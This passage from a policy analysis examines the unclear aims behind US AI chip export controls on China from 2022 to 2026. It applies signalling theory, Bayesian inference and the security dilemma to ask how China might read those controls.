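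Also on 16 November, the House Select Committee on the CCP published a response from its chairman, Representative John Moolenaar, in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Like the department, Moolenaar praised the rule for closing loopholes. But he also said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", and that the rule would help protect America's lead in the AI race.

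### Where the statements conflict

| Date | Statement or act | Goal it implies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Sullivan: "as large of a lead as possible" | Largest possible lead | When a lead is large enough |
| April 2023 | Yellen and Sullivan: narrow controls, aimed at military technology | Keeping technology from the armed forces | How officials decide what is military |
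| Late 2023 | Raimondo: much of it done in "five or six years" | Perhaps a temporary delay | Whether access returns after that |
| December 2024 | Raimondo: holding China back is "a fool's errand" | A lead won by advancing faster | What the controls are for |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Fixed lag for the middle tier, denial for China | How long China's block lasts |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Denial to adversaries | Which level of chip counts |
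| July and August 2025 | H20 licences during trade talks | Leverage | What a further concession would cost |
| January 2026 | H200 rule | Keeping chips from the military, protecting American supply, revenue | Whether the ceiling will rise |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Enforcing the existing cap; in the regulation, something close to denial | What the cap is for |
| November 2026 | Moolenaar: "simply not for sale" | Denial, or the largest possible lead | Which chips are the "most advanced" |

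Some of these statements can be reconciled fairly easily. Raimondo may have thought that controls would give American companies time to move ahead, which would explain why she tightened the rules even though she called holding China back futile. Moolenaar's remark does not strictly contradict the H200 sales, because Nvidia now makes better chips than the H200.

The 2022 and 2023 statements are harder to reconcile. Any restriction that weakens China's chip industry helps the US gain the largest possible lead, whether or not the restricted technology has a military use. Sullivan could answer that advanced chips are military technology, so seeking the largest lead in them is still a narrow policy. But that depends on what counts as advanced, which officials never defined.

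The sharpest conflict is between the two 2026 rules, both now in force. Under the January rule, Commerce has approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies. The November rule is meant to make it harder for companies like these to train advanced models on American chips abroad. The chips would be just as useful for training in Shanghai as in Malaysia. Commerce would surely find it easier to inspect a data centre in Malaysia than one in China, so a preference for selling chips under conditions the United States can check would not seem to explain the conflict.

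The declared purpose of the new end-use control was to bring remote access into line with physical shipments, but the review policies for the two do not match either. A Chinese company that wants Nvidia's Blackwell chips shipped to it faces a presumption of denial. If a Malaysian data centre applies for the same chips to rent them to that company, the control provides for case-by-case review.

### Why the ambiguity persists

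The Commerce Department issues export control rules, but Defense, Energy and State take part in the decisions, and the White House can overrule Commerce, as it did over a chip similar to the A800. By November 2026 the Treasury was writing rules too. Each department may have its own reasons for wanting a control, but readers of the published rule see only the version the departments settled on.

Congress has its own aims, so even a president who announced a precise goal could not promise that Congress would respect it. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on Europe, argues that the White House believes China's technological rise "cannot be stopped, only shaped", while Congress still thinks denial is feasible and necessary. According to Tang, bills before the Senate would let Congress review licences for advanced chips, have Commerce track where chips go, and compel the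 Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions. The House has passed its own bill on remote access.

Allied governments took a narrower view from the start. In late 2023, CSIS found that neither Japan nor the Netherlands named China as a country of concern in its controls. Japan had made 23 types of technology subject to a licence. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, told The Wire China that Japan mainly wanted to prevent China from developing AI for military use, and that its government would rather lose the sales than clash with the United States. American officials who want allied help therefore have a reason to describe the controls as narrow and military, but they also have a reason to sound more ambitious in front of Congress, and Chinese officials hear both descriptions.

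A rule is also easier to pass if its supporters do not have to agree on its purpose. Republican lawmakers welcomed the 2022 controls and wanted more. The three largest American toolmakers protested that the rules hurt them against foreign rivals, but they cooperated enough to persuade many officials that targeted controls could work, according to a person familiar with the talks. They also continued to do a great deal of business in China. If officials had announced a goal of permanent denial, toolmakers and allies would probably have resisted more. If officials had announced a fixed lag, many in Congress would have objected. The remote-access rule avoids the same argument, because people who disagree about how far behind China should be can still agree that Chinese companies should not get around a ban by renting access to the banned technology.

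### Whether the aims are clear enough

Triolo finds three purposes in the Commerce Department's documents: denying adversaries military, surveillance and cyber capabilities, preserving American advantages, and building supply chains around trusted countries. He sees "unclear long-term strategic goals" behind all three. He also cites the view of Kevin Wolf, a former senior official at the Bureau of Industry and Security, that export controls were never designed to maintain American technological dominance. Rostoum wants Washington to choose between slowing China, competing alongside it, and making the United States resilient whatever China does.

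Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says American policy aims to slow Chinese AI and give the United States more time, but calls the policy "inconsistent and mercurial". It objects to the means, because the White House relaxed chip controls while Congress tried to tighten them, and allies could not plan around either.

Others think the aim has been clear all along. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster see the rules since 2022 as one effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use for frontier AI, whether military or civilian. Sullivan told The Wire China why, saying that frontier AI will bring strategic, military and intelligence advantages that America should "never surrender" to a competitor. On this reading, the officials who argued over the A800, H20 and H200 chips all wanted to keep America's lead and disagreed about how best to do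 it.

This reading is right about the direction of policy, since neither administration has proposed letting China catch up in AI. But it does not specify how large the US lead should be or whether the cap should rise, and American officials have not agreed on either.

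## How a rival infers intent from words and actions

American officials have given several goals for the same controls, so a Chinese planner has to decide how much weight to give each speech and rule. Scholars of international relations have worked on this problem since the Cold War, mostly with military threats in mind. They start by asking whether a government with different intentions would have said or done the same thing. If it would, the statement or action doesn't help distinguish between those intentions.

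### What words can reveal

Cheap talk is a statement that speakers can make without any disadvantage to themselves, whatever they intend. Janet Yellen's assurance in April 2023 that Washington did not want to stifle China's modernization is close to cheap talk. A government that only wanted to keep chips from the Chinese military would have said it, but so would one that wanted to hold back China's whole economy, because it too would prefer that China not rush to build its own chips.

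Robert Jervis drew a similar distinction in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to the profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, he separated signals, which a state can send "on the cheap", from indices, which are too costly or too bound up with the state's character to be useful for bluffing. For a technology restriction, a long record of licence decisions is closer to an index than any speech. A government set on denying the technology would defeat its own purpose by approving most applications for ten years. The repeated increases in the US computer threshold between 1993 and 2002 should therefore have reassured a Chinese buyer, whatever the reason for them. But a new control has no record, and the target has to make its most expensive decisions early, before one builds up.

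Some statements reveal intent even when no action backs them. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) argues that a threat can do so because it may damage the whole relationship with the other state, which a state would not want to risk over an issue it cares little about. By the same reasoning, hostile statements about technology should tell a target more than friendly ones. Jake Sullivan's call for "as large of a lead as possible" gave China a reason to spend more on its own chips, and a government content with a modest lead would have wanted to avoid giving it that reason. The inference is uncertain because American officials also speak to Congress, where sounding tough is an advantage.

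### Actions that are hard to imitate

A costly signal is an act with drawbacks that would deter a state with different intentions from imitating it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two kinds. Leaders can sink costs by paying up front, for example to mobilize troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they do not follow through, usually because voters would punish them. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely.

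Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two methods differ in when the state takes a loss and in whether that loss depends on what it does later. The possible combinations of these two properties give four methods. Quek's examples are mostly military, so the technology examples below are hypothetical.

| Method | When the state pays | Does the cost depend on keeping its word? | Possible signal that a restriction is limited |
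|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Licensing a large batch of advanced chips without asking for anything in return |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A law that ends the control on a set date, so that officials must win a vote to extend it |
| Installment cost | Later | No | An office to inspect exported chips, which the restrictor has to fund every year |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it gets money back if it keeps its word | A deposit that an outside body returns in stages as the restrictor raises the cap |

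In Quek's experiments, all four methods made a commitment more credible when costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when costs were low. American officials have not used even the simplest method in the table for their main chip rules since 2022, and none of those rules has an end date.

Leaders may also find it harder to make an assurance credible than a threat. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that voters often punish a leader who backs down from a threat, but a hawkish public has little reason to punish one who breaks a promise to an adversary. Yoder cites experiments in which the penalty for breaking an assurance was absent or weaker than the penalty for abandoning a threat. However, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a study of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their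 survival, cites a survey experiment that found the penalty could be enough to make assurances credible.

On chips, Yoder's point seems the stronger one when it comes to Congress, because many members want tighter controls and would welcome a broken promise to loosen them. Nvidia and the toolmakers have money at stake and would not welcome a breach, so a promise about chips has some domestic defenders. However, the toolmakers cooperated with the 2022 rules despite protesting.

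Sunk costs have a different weakness as signals. Patell and Guest argue that an aggressive state gains more from calming its rivals than a restrained one does, so it would willingly incur the same sunk costs to look restrained. This also applies to technology restrictions. A restrictor set on permanent denial benefits greatly if the target believes that access will soon return and puts off building factories, so it might well accept higher sunk costs to create that belief than a restrictor that wanted only a short delay.

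Patell and Guest also discuss what they call the type-shift problem, which is that even if a rival believes the present government is restrained, the next one may not be. Chip policy has already shifted between governments, as the Trump administration dropped its predecessor's AI Diffusion Rule. That change loosened the controls, but a rival that saw it has no reason to assume that an assurance would last longer than the rule did.

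### Reassurance by taking a risk

In the political scientist Andrew Kydd's model of reassurance, a trustworthy state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side, and an untrustworthy one prefers exploitation. Each state is unsure which kind it is facing. A trustworthy state can reveal itself by taking a cooperative step that leaves it exposed, as long as trustworthy states will run greater risks for cooperation than untrustworthy ones. The step must be risky enough to deter an untrustworthy state but not so risky that a trustworthy one would refuse.

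An early relaxation of a technology restriction can help the target infer the restrictor's intent if the target could use it to catch up. A restrictor that wanted a fixed lag might accept that risk for the sake of stable trade, but one that wanted permanent denial would not. The relaxation is weak evidence of intent, however, if the restrictor profits from selling the goods or makes sure that they cannot help the target much.

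Yoder is less optimistic than Kydd about how often such steps are available, because they usually expose honest states to harm too. A state that cuts its forces to reassure one rival is weaker against all the others. A restrictor that sold advanced chipmaking tools to prove that it only wanted its rival to lag might let the rival catch up. If honest restrictors will not take strong steps, they can take only weak ones that any restrictor could imitate.

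Yoder also finds that shifts in power make it harder for states to reassure their rivals. A rising state has reason to behave well while others can still stop it, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it will do later. Yoder's main example is China, whose cooperation in the early 2000s did not settle American doubts. In AI the roles may be reversed. If the United States is pulling ahead, China must consider whether Washington would still sell it anything once it no longer needed Chinese customers or minerals.

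The target may also be unable to tell which issue lies behind an action. Nazi Germany claimed in the 1930s that it only wanted to unite ethnic Germans, and a restrictor that wants to weaken a whole economy has a similar reason to say its concern is weapons. Details of the rules can sometimes help. The remote-access rule of November 2026 exempts commercial recommender systems, which a restrictor trying to do as much economic damage as possible would probably have covered, so the exemption is some evidence against economic warfare. It does not help much in deciding whether the goal for advanced AI is denial or a lag, because a restrictor with either goal could have granted it.

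### Two readings of the same concession

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much an observation should change a belief. Suppose a target thinks the restrictor is equally likely to want permanent denial, a fixed lag or a temporary delay, so each has a probability of 1/3. The restrictor then tightens its controls. The target judges the probability of this to be 0.9 if the restrictor wants denial, 0.3 if it wants a lag and 0.5 if it wants a delay. Multiplying each by 1/3 gives 0.30, 0.10 and about 0.17. Dividing each result by their sum, about 0.57, gives new probabilities of about 0.53 for denial, 0.18 for a lag and 0.29 for a delay.

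A year later the restrictor loosens its controls to allow sales of a better chip. Taken at face value, this move is unlikely from a restrictor that wants denial (0.1), likely from one that wants a lag (0.6), and somewhat less likely from one that wants a delay (0.4), which might wait until the end date. The target's belief that the restrictor wants denial falls from 0.53 to 0.19.

Now suppose the target suspects that the sale is meant to keep it dependent. A restrictor that wanted to hold the target back permanently might sell it chips to take customers away from the target's own manufacturers. The target then estimates that such a restrictor would loosen its restrictions with probability 0.6, and leaves the other two numbers unchanged.

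| Goal | Starting belief | After the tightening | After the loosening, at face value | After the loosening, if it may be a bid for dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent denial | 1/3 | 0.53 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| Fixed lag | 1/3 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| Temporary delay | 1/3 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.22 |

The same concession reassures the target in one case and slightly alarms it in the other. The figures are invented, but the mechanism doesn't depend on their exact values. Only the ratios between the three probabilities matter, so halving all three would not change the result. If they are equal, as they nearly are for cheap talk, the target's beliefs don't change.

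The target's belief in denial rises from 0.53 to 0.59 only because the loosening makes a temporary delay seem less likely. Under the suspicious reading, a restrictor that wants denial is as likely to loosen as one that wants a lag, so the target still thinks denial is three times as likely as a lag. The concession therefore does little to reassure or frighten the target.

A target may be unsure which reading is right. If it assigns probability q to the idea that a restrictor bent on denial would sell chips to create dependence, the chance of loosening under denial becomes 0.1 + 0.5q. With these numbers, the concession lowers belief in denial as long as q is below 0.75, so a target can be quite suspicious and still find a concession mildly reassuring.

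Some concessions would reassure the target under either reading. Selling advanced chipmaking tools helps the target's manufacturers instead of taking their customers, so it makes no sense as a bid for dependence. If a restrictor that wanted denial would sell tools with probability 0.05, and one that wanted a lag or a delay would do so with probability 0.2, a sale would cut the target's belief that the goal is denial from 0.53, its level after the tightening, to 0.22. For a suspicious target, tools would be much better evidence than chips, but Yoder's problem applies here too, because even a restrictor with limited aims would rarely take the risk of selling them.

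### How leaders judge intentions in practice

Leaders do not simply read a rival's intent from its costly actions. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and interviews with former officials to examine how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged Soviet intentions and how British governments judged Nazi Germany's. Officials who saw the same costly action often disagreed about whether it meant anything, though their views should have shifted in the same direction if such actions revealed intent clearly.

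When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Carter concluded that its aims were expansionist. His secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, thought the invasion was an aberration and kept his earlier view that the Soviets were merely opportunistic. Carter's reaction was partly personal. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, six months earlier, believed they had reached an understanding, and took Brezhnev's excuse for the invasion as an insult.

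In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev accepted unequal cuts in medium-range missiles and began to withdraw from Afghanistan. Both were sacrifices for the Soviet Union. President Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz came to believe that Soviet aims had changed, though Reagan also relied heavily on his personal liking for Gorbachev. Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary until 1987, did not change his mind. He wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal meant that the Soviet Union had given up "its long-term aggressive designs".

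Personal impressions could also mislead. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain thought him "a man who could be relied upon" to keep a promise, but some colleagues who looked at Hitler's record disagreed. Intelligence agencies instead inferred intentions mostly from the number and quality of the adversary's weapons. The American agencies did not revise their estimates of Soviet aims until mid-1989, about a year after Reagan and Shultz did.

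These cases are an imperfect guide to Beijing. All the observers worked for Western democracies, because the records of other governments were too thin, and none of them was judging an export control. But if Chinese officials behave similarly, technical rules are a poor way to communicate with leaders. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders respond to vivid and personal information and neglect abstract information, and a performance-density threshold is very abstract. A sudden cutoff of a famous company such as Huawei would make a much stronger impression than a quiet amendment that affected more chips.

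Engineers and planning agencies do read the thresholds. They may judge those thresholds as intelligence agencies judge weapons, by what the restricting country could cut off rather than what it has chosen to allow. Officials in the same government could then draw different conclusions about Washington's goal from the same rule. *Decoding Intentions*, a study of signalling in AI policy from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, warns that even costly signals can confuse some audiences.

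Jervis later argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that these errors follow patterns. One is that people see another government's behaviour as more centralized and planned than it is. The H20 decision of 2025 could lead to this mistake, because a foreign observer might see a plan where some American officials saw only a shortage of staff. In the example above, such an observer would set q too high and might mistake a muddle for an attempt to create dependence.

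### When it makes sense to plan for the worst

A more basic objection is that a target has no use for signals. Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer hold that states must assume the worst about one another's intentions. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe the opposing view, that benign states should be able to find signals costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk sending. If offensive realists are right, a target will respond the same way whether the restrictor wants denial, a lag or a delay, so an unclear goal makes no difference.

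The claim that leaders believe the worst about a rival's intentions fits Yarhi-Milo's cases poorly. Chamberlain greatly underestimated his rival's hostility, Vance never accepted the hostile reading, and Reagan gave it up. But a target can plan for the worst without believing in it. Suppose building a domestic chip industry costs 1 unit and being cut off without one costs 10. The target should then build whenever it puts the probability of permanent denial above 0.1. If it took the loosening of restrictions at face value and lowered its estimate to 0.19, it would still build, and an outsider might wrongly conclude that it had ignored the concession.

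If being cut off costs only 3 units, the target should build when its belief in denial is above 1/3. Now the loosening matters a great deal. At face value it brings belief down to 0.19 and the target stops building, but as a possible bid for dependence it leaves belief at 0.59 and the target carries on. Signals affect behaviour when they move a belief across the point where the decision changes. A restrictor that wants to be reassuring does not have to convince the target completely, only enough to get it below that point. (How the length of a restriction affects the investment is a separate calculation.)

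Worst-case planning makes most sense when being unprepared would be disastrous, or when preparation takes too long for the target to wait for better evidence. Chip factories take that long to build, and lacking them may be disastrous for a government that regards AI as a military necessity. Worst-case planning also makes sense when a restricting government would send the same signals whatever its intent, as with most public assurances, because the target then learns very little by waiting.

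A drastic response makes less sense when a smaller precaution would be enough, such as a stockpile that lasts until the restricting state's next decision. According to Yoder, when the United States could not tell what a rising China wanted, it hedged by competing with China, neither trusting its cooperative behaviour nor going to war to prevent its rise.

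## The security dilemma argument and its objections

In what scholars call a security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and prompt it to respond. If China builds chip factories in case it is permanently cut off from foreign chips, for example, officials in Washington may think it is preparing for conflict and tighten their restrictions.

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account. No authority stands above states to enforce their promises, so each has to protect itself, often by means that could also be used to attack. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also cut off German trade or isolate German colonies, so German leaders had reason to worry whatever British leaders wanted.

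How much a state worries depends mostly on what would happen if it trusted a rival and was wrong. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show itself because it was an island, but Austria could not because it had strong powers around it. Similarly, a country with two years' stock of chips can wait for better evidence about the goal of a restriction, while one that would run out in months has to act on a guess.

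### Spirals and failed concessions

Suppose a restrictor tightens its controls and the target responds by spending more on its own chips. Whether the restrictor should then ease off or tighten again depends on which applies, the spiral model or the deterrence model. Jervis described both in 1976, and the MIT course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* compares them.

In the spiral model, one state punishes another in the hope of better behaviour, but the punishment frightens or angers the other state, which behaves worse. The first state concludes that it was too mild and punishes again. In the deterrence model, one state makes a concession and the rival takes it as weakness. The rival then demands more and may ignore later warnings that are meant seriously. Firmness deters an aggressor but worsens a spiral, which conciliation would end. Jervis thinks British leaders in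 the 1930s were so worried about provoking an insecure Germany that they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances.

According to the handout, concessions are more dangerous when the rival is an aggressor and knows it, and when the thing conceded adds to its power. Advanced chips add to a rival's power because it can use them to train models that help its army or its chip designers. Selling them to China might calm it if it is acting out of fear, but would also strengthen it if it is ambitious.

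### When the dilemma is severe

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two conditions. The first is whether attacking is easier than defending, which includes whether striking first brings an advantage. The second is whether defensive weapons and policies look different from offensive ones. A state that builds only fortresses can make itself safer without alarming anyone, because fortresses cannot be used to invade a neighbour, but tanks can be used for either defence or invasion.

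| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Defensive and offensive measures look alike** | The most dangerous case, in which states that only want safety act like aggressors | A milder dilemma, in which states can often all be secure |
| **They look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible, usually with some warning | The safest case |

Jervis thought that Europe before the First World War came close to the most dangerous case and that most periods in history had the milder dilemma.

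These conditions are harder to apply to technology. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, Kot (2025) points out that scholars disagree about what offence and defence mean outside war. Export controls look defensive if they keep a country's own technology out of a rival's weapons, but offensive if they damage the rival's industry. *The Silicon Sword Hanging Over China's Head*, a game-theoretic study of the chip controls, describes the Biden administration's policy as a shift from a defensive posture to an offensive one.

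In the short run, the attacker seems to have the advantage. Officials can cut off a chip supply in a day, and the target may need many years to replace it. Acting first also helps, which is why American officials hurried the first chip restrictions in 2022 and why a target that expects a cutoff has reason to stockpile early. But the stakes are usually lower than in a military rivalry. Jervis thought that nonmilitary tools were rarely powerful enough to threaten a major state's vital interests. AI may be an exception, if leaders are right to expect it to decide future wars.

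### The argument, and whether a target can learn the restrictor's aim

Applied to technology denial, the security dilemma argument has five premises:

1. The restrictor cannot show that its aim is limited.
2. The technology has civilian and military uses, so denial for the sake of defence looks like denial of development.
3. The target hedges by building its own supply and finding leverage over the restrictor.
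4. The restrictor reads the hedge as proof of hostility and tightens its controls.
5. Both end up worse off.

Premise 1 depends on whether states can know one another's intentions. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. In a later book, Rosato examines relationships that supposedly rested on trust, such as Germany's with Russia under Bismarck, and finds that the states still mistrusted each other and competed. He expects the same of the United States and China.

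In *Correspondence* (2015), Glaser, Kydd and colleagues replied to Rosato's article. Glaser holds that states can sometimes learn a rival's motives, because a state that wants only security can give up weapons that an aggressor would need.

Much of this disagreement is about how certain a state has to be. Rosato denies that great powers can be confident about each other's intentions, but the partial learning that Glaser describes can be enough for a target to put off building a chip factory. The exception is when a cutoff would be so disastrous that the target builds anyway.

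"Cannot show" is too strong for the US controls, because officials have not tried the obvious signals, such as an end date for the chip rules.

The American aim may also not be limited. A security dilemma arises between states that would be satisfied with being safe. If American officials want "as large of a lead as possible" for its own sake, Chinese planners who fear denial have understood them correctly. Kot cites a 2018 paper in which Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim take roughly this view, that a dominant state is likely to cut off technology to a rising one to defend its own position.

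### Civilian and military buyers

One objection to premise 2 is that a country can sell to civilian buyers and refuse military ones, so that a defensive restriction does not look like an attack on the rival's whole economy. The United States tried this with China for about thirty years, and Kot's thesis is an attempt to explain why it stopped.

Kot's central concept is distinguishability, which is how easily one state can tell another's military uses of a technology from its civilian ones. Earlier work treated this as a property of the technology. Kot argues that it also depends on the country, especially on how far private companies answer to the state and how closely civilian and military industries work together. Kot predicts that American controls tighten as these ties grow stronger in China.

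The thesis is a single case study. Kot traced China's economic history since 1949 and compared it with changes in US export policy, relying mostly on English-language sources because the question was how Americans saw that history. Kot also collected the additions to the Entity List and used a language model to classify the reasons officials gave for them.

Under Mao the state ran the whole economy, and the United States kept a total embargo on China until 1971. As private companies grew in the reform era, American officials began to treat civilian and military buyers differently. Under a system set up in 1996, Chinese civilian buyers could import computers of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations a second without a licence, but the limit for military buyers was 2,000 million. In 2020 the United States sold China an estimated $22.6 billion of dual-use technology in controlled categories,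 about 98 percent of it without a licence.

Xi Jinping's policy of military-civil fusion, which draws civilian companies into defence work, made that distinction harder to maintain. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese entities listed for supporting the military rose from 132 to 712, an increase that accounts for about two-thirds of the growth in Chinese listings. Listed companies can reappear under new names, and Kot argues that officials therefore came to see company-by-company controls as inadequate and restricted the whole country in October 2022.

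This makes premise 2 more precise. A restrictor that cannot separate military buyers from civilian ones is tempted to block them all, and the target then cannot easily tell whether the restrictions are meant to weaken its army or to stop its development.

Kot admits that one case may not generalize, that the thesis leaves out how China sees the United States, and that hostility towards China might cause both the controls and the belief that Chinese companies cannot be told apart from the army. The 1980s support this last possibility. The United States wanted China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, so it sold China torpedoes and artillery-locating radar, and it did not matter much which Chinese users benefited.

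The evidence also has problems. Kot measures American fear by the strictness of the controls, so the thesis cannot show separately that blurred lines caused the fear and that the fear caused the controls. The reasons on the Entity List are the government's own, and officials with a different motive might have given the same ones. The earlier distinction also rested partly on trust, since GAO found in 2002 that officials had not checked where exported chipmaking equipment went. Distinguishability probably explains the breadth of the controls better than it explains why American officials wanted them at all.

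### Hedging that began before the controls

China was pursuing self-reliance before the United States restricted its access to chips, so the controls cannot have started the effort. Its 2017 AI plan, which aimed to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, came out a year before the ZTE cutoff and five years before the October 2022 rules.

The controls may still have accelerated China's spending. Testing premise 3 requires an estimate of how much more China spent after each round of controls than it would have spent without them, and we can't get that estimate from the existence of an earlier plan.

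Early hedging does not prove hostile aims either. Jervis noted that governments may resist depending on others even when trade benefits both sides, because a partner can threaten to stop trading. De Gaulle, for example, got his way in the Common Market by threatening to break it up. The United States has subsidized chip manufacturing even though no rival had cut it off from advanced chips.

The two hedges in premise 3 also look different to the restrictor. A domestic chip factory mostly protects the target, somewhat like a fortress, although it can also supply weapons makers. Leverage, such as a threat to stop selling minerals, works only because it can hurt the restrictor. Jervis thought the safest arrangement would let a state survive a rival's bad faith without being able to threaten anyone. By that standard, a restrictor has more reason to fear the mineral threat than the factory.

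### Reading the hedge as hostility

Jervis gives an example of how a government can treat a precaution as a sign of guilt. In the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty, Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a burglary law, which worries only burglars. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed, having just quoted the Bible: "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Both assumed that any innocent country would see the treaty as defensive, so a Soviet objection was itself suspicious. American officials who are sure that their controls threaten only the Chinese military could make the same mistake by suspecting companies that try to do without American chips.

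The evidence that American officials reason this way is mixed. Kot quotes the export control experts Martijn Rasser and Kevin Wolf, who think the October 2022 rule reflected a belief that China's ability to make advanced chips was a security risk, whatever the chips were for. An official who believes this will tighten controls when China builds its own supply, even without inferring anything about China's intentions. Some of the tightening had little to do with Chinese hedging. The 2023 thresholds responded to chips that Nvidia, an American company, had redesigned to fall outside the rules.

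Others would say it is correct to read the hedge as hostile. Rush Doshi, whom Kot cites, argues that China has a long-term strategy to displace American influence in Asia. If he is right, there is no dilemma, the deterrence model applies, and easing the controls would be a mistake. China's 2017 plan gives this view some support, because it called for using AI to make leaps in military capability. But Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, found that China's military-civil fusion drew on close study of the American defence industry, so some of what alarms American officials may be copied from their own system.

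Ambition and fear can also be hard to separate. *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (Jervis, 2001) cites scholarship suggesting that Khrushchev wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on West Berlin. That sounds offensive, but he wanted the pressure largely to shore up East Germany and keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, which sounds defensive. China might likewise want to reduce American power in Asia because it feels threatened by that power.

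### Worse off than what?

In a spiral, American companies lose sales and China spends heavily to make chips it could have bought. A restrictor that cares more about its lead than about money might still be content with this. The table gives invented values, from 0 (worst) to 3 (best), to four outcomes for two kinds of restrictor.

| Outcome | Restrictor that wants security | Restrictor that wants a larger lead |
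|---|---|---|
| Narrow controls, target keeps buying | 3 | 2 |
| Broad controls, target keeps buying | 2 | 3 |
| Broad controls, target builds its own | 1 | 1 |
| Narrow controls, target builds its own | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the target keeps buying. A restrictor that wants security can expect 3p from narrow controls and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, from broad ones. Narrow controls are better only if p is above one half, so a restrictor that doubts the target will keep buying chooses broad controls. A target that expects broad controls builds its own supply, and the restrictor gets 1 when it could have had 3. Reassurance could prevent this by raising p.

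A restrictor that wants a larger lead can expect a payoff of 2p from narrow controls and 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, from broad ones. Broad controls are better by 1 whatever p is, so no promise from the target will change the restrictor's choice. This restrictor also ends up with 1, when mutual restraint would have given it 2. Jervis notes that the two sides can still cooperate if they expect to deal with each other indefinitely, since each then has something to lose by cheating.

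Premise 5 therefore holds for both restrictors in the table, but reassurance helps only the one that wants security. The premise would fail for a restrictor that preferred broad controls and a self-reliant rival to selling the rival chips. Officials who think the next few years of AI development will be decisive may well have that preference, because the rival's factories would come too late to matter.

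### Telling a spiral from ordinary rivalry

The outcome alone cannot show which kind of restrictor was involved, because both kinds end with broad controls and a target that builds its own chips. Jervis makes the same point about the Cold War, arguing that hope of gain and fear of loss can produce identical behaviour. Other facts would help distinguish the two kinds of restrictor.

Timing is the easiest evidence to observe when trying to tell a spiral from ordinary rivalry. In a spiral, the target's spending on substitutes should jump after the restrictor tightens its controls, and the restrictor should tighten further when the substitutes improve. In ordinary rivalry, each side would mostly follow its own plans. Comparing the target with countries that spend heavily on chips without facing controls would help show how much of its spending is a reaction. A drop in spending after a credible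 relaxation would be good evidence of a spiral, but the lack of a drop would be weaker evidence against one, because a frightened target may expect the next government to reverse the relaxation.

Each side's response to offers can also help reveal its goals. Suppose China agreed to inspections that could reliably keep chips away from its armed forces. An American government that cared only about military use should be interested, while one that wanted the largest possible lead would refuse. Beijing's response to an offer of civilian chips under inspection would also be evidence of its goals, although it might refuse out of fear of spying.

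Private records would be the best evidence of whether a conflict is a real security dilemma. If it is, Jervis expects such records to show that leaders feared the other side, regretted the conflict and looked for ways to reduce it, while suspecting that friendly gestures were tricks. Khrushchev told a closed party meeting in 1957 that Soviet policy had driven Turkey and Iran towards the United States and Britain. Even that admission does not settle whether the Soviet Union would have accepted less influence over its neighbours. The records of American and Chinese decisions on chips will probably stay closed for decades.

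Even records showing that both sides were afraid would not establish whether better information could have helped. In lecture notes from MIT, the term "spiral model" applies only to conflicts that feed on misperception, while those that come from real competition for security are called tragic. Jervis calls an extreme version of the tragic kind a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety but no available arrangement would make them both safe. If each government believes that it can be secure only with the more advanced AI, they face a deep security dilemma even if they understand each other perfectly.

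## How beliefs about duration change a rival's response

A government's response to a technology restriction depends on how long it expects the restriction to last and whether it expects the permitted level of technology to rise, because some responses take much longer than others to produce results.

### Seven possible responses

| Response | When it makes most sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
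| Stockpile | Temporary delay | Stocks run out or become outdated |
| Evade, through smuggling, shell companies or rented computing power | Permanent denial, or any wide gap | Supply is unreliable, and discovery invites tighter controls |
| Substitute domestic or third-country technology | Permanent denial | It takes years, and the result may be worse or dearer |
| Bargain | Leverage, or a delay that ends on a condition | The restrictor may want nothing in exchange |
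| Retaliate | Leverage, if the restrictor has something to lose | It can confirm the restrictor's fears |
| Use the remaining technology more efficiently | Any goal | The restrictor's companies can copy the methods |
| Accept the gap | Short delay or small fixed lag | It is costly if the restriction proves permanent |

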